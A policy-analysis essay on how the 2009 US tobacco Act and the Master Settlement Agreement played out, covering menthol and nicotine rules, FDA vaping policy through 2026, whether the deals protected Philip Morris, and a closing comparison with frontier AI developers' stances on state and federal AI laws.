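In March 2011, the scientific committee that Congress had told to study menthol concluded that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health. It left the choice of policy to the FDA.

Lorillard and Reynolds had sued the month before over the committee's membership. They argued that three voting members had conflicts of interest because they had advised drug companies that sold products for quitting smoking and had testified against cigarette makers in court. One of the three was Jack Henningfield, the addiction researcher who had supported the bill at the 2007 House hearing. In 2014 a federal judge agreed with the companies, ordered the FDA to reconstitute the committee and barred it from relying on the menthol report. An appeals court overturned the ruling in January 2016 because the companies had not shown that the three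 members' presence had injured them.

This suit kept the FDA from using its advisers' main piece of work for 18 months. The companies gained more from it than from the nonvoting seats that had worried critics in 2009, and they could have sued without those seats.

The FDA proposed a menthol ban in the spring of 2022, eleven years after the committee's report. More than 18.5 million Americans aged 12 or over smoked menthol cigarettes in 2019, according to the agency's figures in CSP Daily News' *FDA withdraws proposed rules banning menthol cigarettes, flavored cigars*. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, called product standards "one of the most powerful tools Congress gave the FDA." At the time, the agency cited research estimating that a ban would prevent between 324,000 and 654,000 deaths over 40 years, or about 8,000 a year at the low end.

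The agency sent a final rule banning menthol cigarettes to the White House in October 2023. Officials there then held dozens of meetings with opponents, including business owners and some civil rights advocates (Tobacco Reporter, *New Administration Withdraws FDA’s Menthol Ban Bid*). The Biden administration put off a decision during the 2024 election year. Other civil rights groups and medical organisations sued in April 2024 because the FDA had missed its own deadline, according to KTVZ. The Trump administration withdrew the proposal on 21 January 2025, its first full day in office. Altria's shares rose by as much as 1.9 per cent on the news (Bloomberg Law, *Menthol Cigarette Ban Proposal Nixed by Trump Administration*, 2025).

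Joseph Califano's 2008 warning of years of procedure and litigation was, if anything, too optimistic, since a menthol ban never reached litigation over a final rule. The FDA had the power to ban menthol, as the Act's supporters had said, but Congress set no deadline. FDLI, an institute for food and drug lawyers, points out that White House review can go on indefinitely when neither a statute nor a court has set a date, so presidents of both parties could let menthol wait. The FDA did issue the picture warnings on time, under a court deadline.

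### The nicotine limit

In July 2017 the FDA first announced a plan to make cigarettes less addictive, but it did not publish a proposal until 16 January 2025, four days before the change of president. FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (2025) would limit nicotine in cigarettes and some other smoked products. The proposed limit was 0.70 milligrams per gram of tobacco, according to PolicyRisk's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (2025). That is roughly 95 per cent less than in an ordinary cigarette. This was the kind of measure that had made Henningfield hopeful about the bill in 2007.

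Tobacco companies argued that such a low limit exceeded the FDA's authority. Bloomberg Government's *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden’s Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut* reports that Mitch Zeller, who ran the agency's tobacco centre until 2022, and several health groups replied that the Act rules out only a reduction to zero. The Act's wording supports Zeller's reading, though a company could still argue that such a low limit amounts to a ban on cigarettes, which only Congress can impose. No court has decided the question because the FDA has not finished the rule.

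The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and the American Lung Association asked the FDA to extend the nicotine limit to e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches, so that smokers could not get their nicotine from those products instead. Others would see that switch as the main benefit of the limit, since a smoker who moves to an e-cigarette no longer inhales smoke.

### The tobacco centre in 2025 and 2026

On 1 April 2025 the health department placed Brian King, the director of the FDA's tobacco centre, on leave. It also dismissed dozens of his staff, including everyone in the two offices that drafted tobacco rules and set policy, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Blad and Walsh (2025) wrote in Education Week that the cuts followed several years in which federal efforts had helped reduce youth vaping. The department also cut the smoking office of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention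 (CDC), whose advertisements featuring former smokers later went off the air for months.

As the Act's supporters had said they would, the industry's fees paid for the FDA's tobacco work, but they could not protect the centre from an administration that wanted a smaller staff.

By then much of the centre's work concerned e-cigarettes, which Americans had hardly heard of when Philip Morris and the Campaign negotiated the bill. The FDA brought them under the Act in 2016. It gave manufacturers of products already on sale time to apply for premarket review, and in 2017 it extended the deadline by four years. A federal judge struck down the extension in 2019. By that time the FDA commissioner was describing an "epidemic-level rise" in vaping among young people.

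In May 2026 the agency adopted a similar policy. On 5 May it authorised its first fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, for devices that check the user's age through a smartphone (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Tobacco Chief Touts Progress After Clearing Flavored E-Cigs*, 2026). Three days later it published guidance on e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches that it had not authorised. Under the guidance, the FDA would generally take no action against these products once the maker's application had passed an initial check for completeness, which does not assess the product's effect on health. For flavoured e-cigarettes, the application also had to contain the data needed for a full review. The FDA promised to publish a list of the products it would not act against. *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) reported that the change could bring hundreds more products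 to market.

Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that some officials who enforce vaping rules learned of the guidance only the night before. The public had no chance to comment. FDA commissioner Marty Makary resigned within days, after industry lobbyists had complained about him for months.

On 14 July the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) sued the FDA, along with the heart and lung charities, the Cancer Society's lobbying arm and others. Most of these groups had led the effort to pass the Act. They argue that the Act requires authorisation before sale and that the court's 2019 ruling already forbids a blanket exception. They also cite the tobacco centre's acting director, who in March had argued publicly against issuing such a list because it could help sell products that no scientist had reviewed. On 28 September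 the FDA (2026) went further and announced that it would consider replacing its premarket review rule. Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* reports that subsidiaries of Altria and Reynolds had by then challenged the rule in court.

Critics of the new policy suspect the industry bought it. KFF Health News' *Trump Bought Tobacco Stocks and Raked In Industry Donations* reports that tobacco interests gave $6 million in 2025 to President Trump's inauguration and to a political committee that supports him. Reynolds gave the committee another $5 million on 30 April 2026, eight days before the guidance. The White House replied that only science had guided its policy and that e-cigarettes and pouches can help adults quit smoking. The timing of a donation proves little by itself. Stronger evidence comes from Zeller, who ran the tobacco centre throughout Trump's first term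 and recalled no political pressure over applications, whereas newspapers reported repeated White House intervention in 2026.

The companies' influence in 2026 seems to have run through the White House, and it looks more like regulatory capture than anything the advisory committee did. Critics in 2009 had looked for capture in the Act's wording and the seats it gave the industry, but the White House could have put the same pressure on any agency. Still, the policy may reduce deaths if the new products mainly replace cigarettes, as Scott Ballin hoped when he asked for stronger incentives to develop alternatives. If they mainly attract teenagers, as they did after 2017, the policy will have repeated a serious mistake.

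### What states and cities did

While the FDA deliberated over menthol cigarettes, some states and cities banned them. Massachusetts ended sales in June 2020. California passed a similar law that August, but tobacco companies paid for a referendum that suspended it until November 2022, when 63 per cent of voters upheld it.

The companies also sued. The Act lets states regulate tobacco sales but not set product standards, and the companies argued that a ban on selling flavoured tobacco was really a standard for how to make it. Federal appeals courts upheld local restrictions in Providence and New York City in 2013, in Los Angeles County in 2022 and in Edina, Minnesota, in 2023. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Los Angeles case. After the federal proposal failed in 2025, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids urged more states and cities to act.

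Preemption has therefore done less harm than Glantz and colleagues feared. States could do nothing about warnings under the 1965 law while the federal government delayed, but under the 2009 Act they could ban the sale of menthol cigarettes without waiting for the FDA. Smokers can still drive to the next state to buy them, and Reynolds responded to California's law by replacing menthol with another cooling chemical, which the state then had to ban as well. A state law to cut nicotine would be much harder to defend in court, because it would plainly be a product standard.

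### Smoking since 2009

Smoking fell steeply after the Act passed. In CDC surveys, the share of adults who smoked fell from 20.6 per cent in 2009 to between 11 and 12 per cent in 2022 and 9.9 per cent in 2024. Among high-school seniors, the share who had smoked in the previous month fell from 20.1 per cent in 2009 to 2.5 per cent in 2024. Both rates fell proportionally faster than before the Act. From 1997 to 2009, the adult rate had dropped by about a sixth and the rate for seniors by a little under half.

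Picture warnings, a menthol ban and a nicotine limit, the strongest measures the Act provided for, cannot have reduced smoking, because none of them took effect nationally. Smoking also fell for reasons other than the Act. Congress raised the federal cigarette tax from 39 cents a pack to $1.01 in April 2009, two months before the Act became law. States raised their own taxes and banned smoking in more places, and in 2019 Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. Vaping also replaced some smoking among teenagers. About 27 per cent of high-school students used e-cigarettes in 2019, and about 8 per cent did in 2024.

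Studies support two effects of the Act. The first is a modest fall in youth smoking, which Courtemanche and his colleagues attribute to the flavour ban. The second comes from *The Real Cost*, an advertising campaign for teenagers that the FDA began in 2014 and paid for with the industry's fees. An evaluation sponsored by the agency estimated that the campaign kept up to 587,000 young people from starting to smoke by late 2016. The evaluation compared teenagers who had seen more of the advertisements with those who had seen fewer, which is weaker evidence than a controlled trial. The figure is also the top of the estimated range, but even half that number would be a substantial gain.

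Alan Blum told the House in 2007 that more people would smoke if the bill passed than if it failed. Nobody can know how many people would have smoked without the Act, but a reassurance effect large enough to outweigh everything else is hard to find in these figures. The figures also count against Risa Lavizzo-Mourey's warning that progress had stalled without a regulator, because youth smoking fell by almost nine-tenths while the FDA's strongest powers went unused.

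## Whether the deals protected the market leader

Philip Morris sold about half of America's cigarettes when it signed the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) in 1998, and still did when Congress passed the 2009 Act. Critics thought the deals helped it keep that share. They argued that a dominant company can support a law that looks strict and still benefit if the law stops rivals from winning the company's customers, raises rivals' costs by more than its own, or keeps new companies out.

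People who agreed on little else said the 2009 Act protected the market leader, Philip Morris. In 2004 a Reynolds spokesman called an early version the "most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades" in Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*. Alan Blum, the doctor who thought the bill a godsend for Philip Morris, told a Senate hearing in 2007 that it could be renamed the "Marlboro Protection Act", as Barker recounts. *Regulating Tobacco May Benefit Cigarette Giant Philip Morris* (Higgins, 2009) quoted Robert Levy of the Cato Institute, who expected the law to "lock in" the company's market share. Glantz and colleagues went furthest, arguing that even a perfect law would benefit Philip Morris because regulation tends to preserve the status quo. That argument is too broad, since a rule that made cigarettes non-addictive would disrupt the status quo.

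Barker saw a precedent in the railways, which at first resisted federal regulation but helped shape the law of 1887 once they thought regulation was inevitable. They hoped the law would bring order to the whole industry. Barker thought the tobacco bill might go further by giving one company an advantage over its competitors.

Philip Morris denied that it would gain an edge, but Vince Willmore, the spokesman for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, conceded to Higgins that the bill could strengthen the company's position. Like his colleague William Corr in 2007, he said that shrinking the whole market mattered more. That is an argument about public health, and it does not establish whether Philip Morris kept its market share or whether the laws were the reason.

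### How the MSA dealt with new cigarette makers

The MSA charges companies for the cigarettes they sell now, although the states had sued over what the companies did in the past. Each company's payment depends on its share of shipments in the previous year. *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch, 2010) puts the charge at 33 cents a pack for 2004 to 2007, or 40 cents including the four earlier state settlements.

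A company that did not sign the agreement would owe nothing. Bulow and Klemperer pointed out that it would have a 40-cent advantage on a product that cost only 20 cents to make. Cheap brands could have taken much of the market, and the states' income would have fallen along with the signatories' sales. The agreement guarded against this by rewarding small companies that signed, charging those that did not, and compensating the large companies for sales they still lost.

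A small company that signed owed nothing on sales up to 125 per cent of its 1997 volume. For Liggett, this exemption covered 400 million packs a year and was worth more than $100 million annually, about as much as the whole company had been worth before the settlement. Philip Morris also paid Liggett $150 million to sign, and another $150 million for three brands that Bulow and Klemperer thought were worth about half that.

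State escrow laws require companies that stayed out to deposit money for every cigarette they sell, as a reserve against future claims. The Maryland General Assembly set the deposit at about 0.94 cents a cigarette for 1999, or 19 cents a pack, rising to 27 cents a pack by 2001. A company could recover its money after 25 years if it had done nothing wrong, but a refund that far off is worth little when the deposit is made.

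Escrow could cost a newcomer more than signing. Bulow and Klemperer explained that a signatory could deduct its payments from taxable income, but a newcomer that stayed out could not deduct its escrow deposits. At a tax rate of about 36 per cent, the newcomer had to earn 55 cents before tax to deposit 35 cents. If signatories raised prices by 35 cents to cover their payments, the newcomer had to raise its own by 55 cents. The law had turned the newcomer's 40-cent advantage into a 20-cent disadvantage.

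States had strong reasons to pass these laws. Heidi Heitkamp, North Dakota's attorney general, told legislators that the state would always receive at least 35 per cent of its payments if it passed the statute, but could lose them all if it did not. An analysis for the Alaska Legislature described the law as a way to build a reserve and level the playing field. That defence has some merit, because a newcomer's cigarettes cause the same diseases as Marlboros. But nobody in the negotiations represented companies founded after 1998. Viscusi and Hersch observed that such a company could not have joined in the deception that the states had sued over, yet would owe the full amount even on a completely safe cigarette.

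The compensation for lost sales is called the non-participating manufacturer adjustment. According to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *The Non-Participating Manufacturers Adjustment And The Model Statute*, the signatories pay the states less in any year when total cigarette sales fall and non-signatories have taken business from them. Bulow and Klemperer calculated that the reduction could reach a dollar for every pack lost beyond the first two percentage points of market share. The first 40 cents of that dollar would go to the companies that had lost the sales. At the time, R.J. Reynolds earned about 25 cents a pack and Brown & Williamson about 20, so either might have made more from losing a sale than from making one, which weakened their reason to fight newcomers by cutting prices.

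The states can avoid the reduction by diligently enforcing their escrow laws, but they and the companies still dispute whether they did. In February 2026 an arbitration panel found that Missouri had not been diligent in 2005, according to Altria's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

The MSA also gave states a financial interest in the companies' survival. By 2005 states had raised $16 billion by selling bonds backed by future settlement payments. When Philip Morris lost an Illinois class action over "light" cigarettes, it had to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal, which threatened its next payment to the states. The value of the tobacco bonds fell by 20 per cent, and California cancelled a bond sale. The Illinois Supreme Court later threw out the verdict.

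The Cato Institute concluded that the MSA had "cartelized" the industry, which is a reasonable description of how the agreement treated newcomers. But the MSA protected every company that signed it, and nothing in its payment formula favoured Philip Morris, the market leader, over Reynolds. Any argument that Philip Morris gained on its large rivals has to rest on other rules.

### Advertising limits and the 2007 date

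Reynolds objected most to the limits on advertising. Its spokeswoman, Maura Payne, told Higgins that when companies can communicate less with customers, "whatever trend is in place is likely to stay in place." Marlboro was already the best-known cigarette in the country, and a challenger had to persuade people to try something new. Companies can also end up spending heavily on advertising mainly because their rivals do. A law that restricts all of them at once saves them that money, whereas it would be illegal for them to agree among themselves to advertise less.

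There is a good argument that marketing limits could instead hurt Philip Morris, whose main rivals competed on price. Bulow and Klemperer thought shareholders might lose from the limits mainly because marketing lets a premium brand keep charging a premium price. No company depended on this more than Philip Morris. In 1993, after discount brands had reached 36 per cent of the market, it cut the price of Marlboro by 40 cents a pack to win smokers back.

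The MSA's limits pushed companies towards competing on price. Viscusi and Hersch found that inflation-adjusted spending on magazine and outdoor advertisements fell from about $690 million in 1998 to $55 million in 2005. Over the same years, discounts, coupons and free packs grew from 76 to 93 per cent of marketing budgets. Most of the rise in marketing spending that supporters of the 2009 Act complained about went on making cigarettes cheaper after the MSA had made them more expensive.

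The 2009 Act added a barrier based on dates. Cigarettes on sale on 15 February 2007 can stay on sale without review, but that exemption covers fewer of Philip Morris's products than critics expected. According to its parent, Altria, most of the cigarettes Philip Morris now sells are "provisional" products, introduced or changed between that date and 22 March 2011. The company had to file reports claiming substantial equivalence, but it could keep selling the products while the FDA considered the reports. The FDA later decided not to review some provisional products, and those can stay on sale indefinitely.

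A company must now get clearance before it launches a cigarette. It can compare its product with another maker's 2007 cigarette, but it will know less about how that cigarette was made. Philip Morris can choose from dozens of its own 2007 cigarettes. Every company that was in business before March 2011 has this advantage, but Philip Morris had the most sales to protect.

### What a fixed cost does to a small company

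Much of the cost of premarket review does not depend on how many packs a company sells. Laboratory tests, lawyers and record-keeping cost about the same for a popular cigarette as for an obscure one. Suppose that complying with the rules costs every manufacturer $10 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration:

| Packs sold in a year | Compliance cost per pack |
|---|---|
| 3.4 billion (roughly Philip Morris in 2024) | 0.3 cents |
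| 100 million | 10 cents |
| 10 million | $1 |

The smallest company would have to charge a dollar more per pack to cover compliance, while Philip Morris would have to add almost nothing. A real small company would probably spend less than $10 million because it sells fewer varieties, but its cost per pack would still be much higher. Altria reports that its extra costs of complying with the Act have not been material in any quarter. Size made much less difference to costs before the Act. Bulow and Klemperer found that Philip Morris's average costs were only 5 cents a pack lower than Lorillard's, although it sold more than five times as many cigarettes.

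Companies pay the fees that fund the FDA's tobacco work in proportion to their market share, which looks fairer, but because the total is fixed, the leader gets a slight advantage. Bulow and Klemperer had noticed the same advantage in the payments under the McCain bill. When a company sells one more pack, its share of the fees goes up, but the same total is spread over more packs, including all those it already sells. If the fee averaged 6 cents a pack, an additional sale would cost a company with half the market 3 cents and a company with a tenth of it 5.4 cents. That difference of 2.4 cents is too small to decide who leads the market.

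### Philip Morris's share of the market

Viscusi and Hersch collected year-end market shares for the year before the MSA and the seven years after it. This table combines Reynolds and Brown & Williamson in every year because they merged in 2004.

| Share of cigarette sales (%) | 1997 | 1998 | 2001 | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris | 48.7 | 49.4 | 51.0 | 50.4 | 48.7 |
| Reynolds and Brown & Williamson | 40.2 | 39.0 | 33.2 | 32.0 | 28.2 |
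| Lorillard | 8.7 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| All others | 2.3 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 13.9 |

Philip Morris ended the period with exactly the market share it started with, which fits the prediction that advertising limits would freeze the market, but the rest of the table does not fit. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson together lost 12 percentage points, and small companies gained almost as much despite the escrow laws. The figures somewhat exaggerate the small companies' success. One of them had bought several of its brands from Brown & Williamson, and every major company lost share during the small companies' large jump in 2004, which suggests that the data began to cover small makers more fully. But small companies had already more than tripled their share by 2003.

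Viscusi and Hersch also calculated a standard index of concentration, which sums the squares of the companies' market shares. It rose only slightly, from 3,292 in 1997 to 3,336 in 2005. If Reynolds and Brown & Williamson had been one company from the start, the index would have fallen from 4,066 to 3,336. Viscusi and Hersch concluded that the MSA had not made the market more concentrated.

The evidence on market share is thinner for the 2009 Act. Philip Morris had about 51 per cent of the market in May 2009, according to Higgins. Its total share in 2024 was at least 42 per cent, because Marlboro alone had that much, according to Morningstar's *Altria Group Inc*. Its share seems to have been slipping recently, as Altria estimates that its cigarette shipments fell by 7 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 6.5 per cent for the industry. Discount brands had risen to 32.9 per cent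 of the market by then, from about 27 per cent in 1998.

Philip Morris is still the market leader, but it has not visibly gained share since the Act. Marlboro, however, has gained about eight points since the late 1990s, when it sold about 8.2 billion packs a year, or 34 per cent of the market.

### Higher profits on fewer cigarettes

Market share doesn't fully measure protection, because a company can also benefit by charging more. The next table compares Philip Morris before the MSA and in 2024. The earlier figures come from Bulow and Klemperer and from Viscusi and Hersch. The later ones are based on Altria's accounts and the cigarette revenue in *Segment Reporting*. Dividing Altria's excise tax bill of $3.5 billion by the tax of $1.01 a pack gives the approximate number of packs.

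| | Late 1990s | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Packs sold in a year | 11.7 billion | About 3.4 billion |
| Manufacturer's price per pack | $1.00 for premium brands | About $4.80 after federal tax |
| Payments to states per pack | None before the settlements | About $1 |
| Operating profit per pack | About 40 cents | About $3 |
| Total operating profit | About $4.7 billion | $10.8 billion, including cigars |

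The 40 cents is an estimate. The industry averaged about 35 cents, and Philip Morris must have earned more because Reynolds and Brown & Williamson earned less. Consumer prices roughly doubled over the period, so Philip Morris's profit on each pack rose almost fourfold after inflation. Its total profit rose slightly in real terms, even though it sold about 70 per cent fewer packs.

According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), Jeremy Bulow wrote in 2006 that the MSA had "preserved tobacco companies' profits" at the expense of smokers.

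Share prices might show how much of this investors attributed to the deals. Viscusi and Hersch note that news of the companies' plans to settle the state suits raised their share prices, but investors may have been welcoming the end of the lawsuits rather than protection from competitors. The 2009 Act is even harder to study this way. Versions of it had been before Congress for five years, so its passage surprised few investors, and the vote came during a financial crisis that was moving share prices across the market.

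### Premarket review and e-cigarettes

Premarket review has mattered much more for e-cigarettes than for cigarettes, because few companies want to enter a shrinking cigarette market. Makers of e-cigarettes and other products that came under the Act in 2016 eventually had until September 2020 to apply. By September 2022 the FDA had dealt with more than 99 per cent of the on-time applications. Most were for e-cigarettes, and it rejected the vast majority of those. Many of the rejected companies sold flavoured products and lacked strong enough evidence that the benefit to adult smokers outweighed the risk to young people. In April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA had given them fair notice of what it wanted.

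This is close to what critics of the Act had predicted. Premarket review kept out small, law-abiding companies that could not afford or produce the evidence for a new kind of product, while cigarettes from before 2007 needed no evidence. But many other companies ignored the rules and sold their products without applying. Altria estimates that flavoured disposable vapes make up about 70 per cent of the e-cigarette market, and believes that most of them have evaded review.

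The illegal products also hurt Philip Morris. Altria believes that smokers switching to other products, mainly these vapes, accounted for two to three percentage points of the fall in cigarette sales in 2025. It has repeatedly asked the FDA for stronger enforcement, which would protect its cigarettes and its authorised e-cigarettes.

Even so, Altria has done badly in e-cigarettes. In December 2018 it paid $12.8 billion for 35 per cent of Juul, then the leading brand. It wrote off nearly all of the investment before giving up the stake in 2023. Altria then bought NJOY, one of the few e-cigarette makers with FDA authorisation. Juul sued over patents, and the US International Trade Commission banned imports and sales of NJOY's main product. In 2025 Altria wrote off another $2.1 billion, mainly because it no longer expected the government to clear illegal vapes from the market quickly.

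The review process has also slowed Altria's other new products. The Act gives the FDA 180 days to decide on an application, but Altria applied in May 2020 for its original nicotine pouches, small packets that users place under the lip, and still had no decision in February 2026. Altria could keep selling the pouches in the meantime because they had been on the market in 2016, an advantage that later entrants lacked. Yet its pouch brand had only 8.2 per cent of the oral tobacco market in 2025, when pouches made up more than half of that market.

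Philip Morris's dominance of cigarettes did not carry over to the products that are replacing them. Altria says more than half of American nicotine users now choose something other than cigarettes. By September 2026, subsidiaries of both Altria and Reynolds were challenging the premarket review rule in court, which they would have had little reason to do if the rule mainly protected them.

### How much the laws contributed

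Philip Morris had most of its advantages before either deal. In the 1990s only about one smoker in ten changed brands each year, and cigarette makers had been unable to advertise on radio or television since 1971. Philip Morris would probably have remained the leader for many years without the deals. Critics predicted that its share would stay stable, but customer loyalty could also produce that result.

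The experience of the market leader's rivals also counts against the charge. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson signed the same MSA and had the protection of the same escrow laws, but their brands were weaker and they still lost almost a third of their combined market share. Altria also lists the settlements' effect on cigarette prices among its competitive disadvantages, although companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of.

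The case that the MSA helped keep profits high is stronger. Without the escrow laws, a newcomer could have undercut Marlboro by the full cost of the settlements, now about $1 a pack, and Philip Morris would have found it harder to raise its prices. But the escrow laws cannot account for all of Philip Morris's profit. A newcomer that paid the same $1 could still charge much less than Marlboro if it accepted a profit of less than $3 a pack. Discount brands do this, yet more expensive cigarettes still have two-thirds of the market. Brand loyalty probably explains more of the profit than the escrow laws do.

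The 2009 Act seems to have had less effect on cigarettes. Philip Morris did not gain share after it passed, the fees are small, and the limits on advertising added to existing ones. The 2007 date gave established brands a lasting privilege, which would matter a great deal if someone wanted to sell a new kind of cigarette. So far, the privilege has protected Philip Morris mainly from competitors who might never have appeared.

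### Whether the advantage harmed public health

Weak competition normally harms customers by raising prices, but higher cigarette prices also prevent disease. Bulow and Klemperer wrote that price competition was not the main goal in this industry, and even suggested that Liggett, the discount seller, should probably close or merge with another company.

By a rough calculation, if Philip Morris's profit per pack had only kept up with inflation since the late 1990s, it would now be about 80 cents, and its cigarettes would cost about $2.20 less. On an $8 pack, that is a price cut of more than a quarter. If sales change by 4 per cent for every 10 per cent change in price, as the Federal Trade Commission's staff assumed in 1997, smokers would buy about 11 per cent more. To the extent that the MSA's barriers to newcomers raised the profit per pack, they probably reduced smoking. This supports Willmore's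 view that the size of the market matters more than who leads it.

Philip Morris's customers pay roughly $7.5 billion a year in extra profit, and smokers are poorer than average. A tax of $2.20 a pack would reduce smoking just as much, and governments could spend the proceeds on helping people quit.

The barriers could do more harm if they keep smokers from safer products. Payne warned in 2009 that the bill would make it very difficult, "if not impossible", to bring such products to market. The process has certainly been slow for legal products, and Altria itself waited six years. But many smokers have switched anyway, often to vapes that nobody has tested. Some of them may have been better off than if they had kept smoking, but worse off than if they had switched to a product the FDA had reviewed.

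Tobacco companies also use their high profits to fight regulation, as Philip Morris did when it sued over the picture warnings. A company that earns almost $11 billion a year from smoked tobacco can easily afford such lawsuits, and each year of delay is worth far more to it than the lawsuits cost.

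## AI developers and the laws proposed for their own industry

Philip Morris fought regulation for decades before asking for it, while frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began asking within months of chatbots becoming popular. The developers have since disagreed about which laws to accept, and groups that campaign for AI safety have disagreed about what to give up in exchange for a federal law.

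### From licences to disclosure

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most powerful AI models. Critics suspected that he wanted a licence that would be easier for his company to obtain than for smaller rivals. Congress passed no such law, and the first serious test of what regulation developers would accept came in California.

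SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them if they broke the rules and catastrophic harm followed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, asked for changes and won several. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed the bill.

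Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later explained the company's caution in those years in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June 2026. He wrote that nobody then knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, and that an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. The reasoning is sound, but these laws were also easy for Anthropic to support, since it already published much of this information voluntarily.

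### SB 53 and the charge of regulatory capture

California enacted a disclosure law, SB 53, in September 2025, three weeks after Anthropic endorsed it. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 15 days. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of state and federal proposals, puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

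The next month David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. SB 53 gives little support to the charge, because its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic and excludes nearly all start-ups.

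The law is also easy to comply with, so it is not much of a barrier to competitors. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, noted that Elon Musk's company xAI meets the law's requirements with a bare framework written in general terms.

Sacks was right that Anthropic had encouraged other states. Amodei wrote that the company helped pass SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and, in 2026, Illinois's SB 315. But the three laws have substantially identical disclosure rules, according to Bullock, so a developer that complies in California has already done most of what the other two require. The main differences are that New York and Illinois require developers to report incidents within 72 hours and that Illinois also requires outside audits.

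OpenAI and Anthropic also had their clearest disagreement about lawsuits in Illinois. OpenAI backed a separate bill there that would have protected developers from liability if their models contributed to a catastrophe, provided they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. Because claims after a catastrophe could be very large, the protection would have been worth far more to a developer than the cost of publishing a few reports.

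The dispute in Congress was over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. In 2025, some Republicans tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation without setting any federal rules. Amodei publicly opposed the plan, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. After that, supporters of preemption had to offer something in return.

### The Great American AI Act

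On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that she decided to take part because Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April, could find and exploit weaknesses in software.

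Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* sets out what the federal government would gain:

- Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would publish their safety frameworks, as in California. The frameworks would cover any foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage.
- Every six months these developers would have an independent organisation check their compliance and judge whether their precautions were adequate. The auditors would need a federal licence.
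- Developers would report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger was imminent.
- Violations would cost up to $1 million a day.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would license the auditors and receive $100 million a year for three years.

In exchange, states could not for three years enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still regulate how companies and individuals use AI.

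Most of the response concerned preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing minimum into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify displacing state laws. NetChoice, a technology industry group, broadly supported the draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime".

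### Bullock's case for fixing the draft

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, agreed with the critics about preemption but thought many of them undervalued the rest of the draft. He called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but concluded that it would do more harm than good if Congress passed it unchanged.

He argues for the federal framework mainly because it would give the government power to write detailed rules. Illinois law requires auditors to be competent and to follow accepted standards, but it does not define those standards or expressly let a state agency define them. Developers choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient. CAISI could counter this by setting minimum requirements for audits, policing conflicts of interest and revoking licences. The Commerce Department could likewise set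 a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which might force xAI to publish a more useful one.

Bullock also argued that federal officials need practice regulating AI, because they will have to regulate it if it threatens national security within the next decade, or even the next two years, and they cannot learn how in a few months. Eight days after the draft appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newest models. In practice, the order forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Whether or not the order was justified, officials had improvised it under a law written for other purposes, and the company had no formal way to contest it beforehand.

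The draft had gaps even as a safety law. An auditor could find that a developer's precautions were inadequate, but it was unclear whether the developer would then have to act. Employees would have federal protection for reporting violations of federal law, but not for reporting serious dangers that were legal. Trahan's office indicated it might fix both problems.

Preemption was a bigger obstacle because nobody knew how far it would reach. Trahan's office said it would cover the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law on disclosing training data, and part of a California law on watermarks. Bullock expected courts to apply it to more laws. No existing federal statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", but judges interpreting similar language have usually looked at what a state law does in practice. Bullock cited California's ban on selling meat from animals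 that could not walk when they reached the slaughterhouse. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only the federal government could do.

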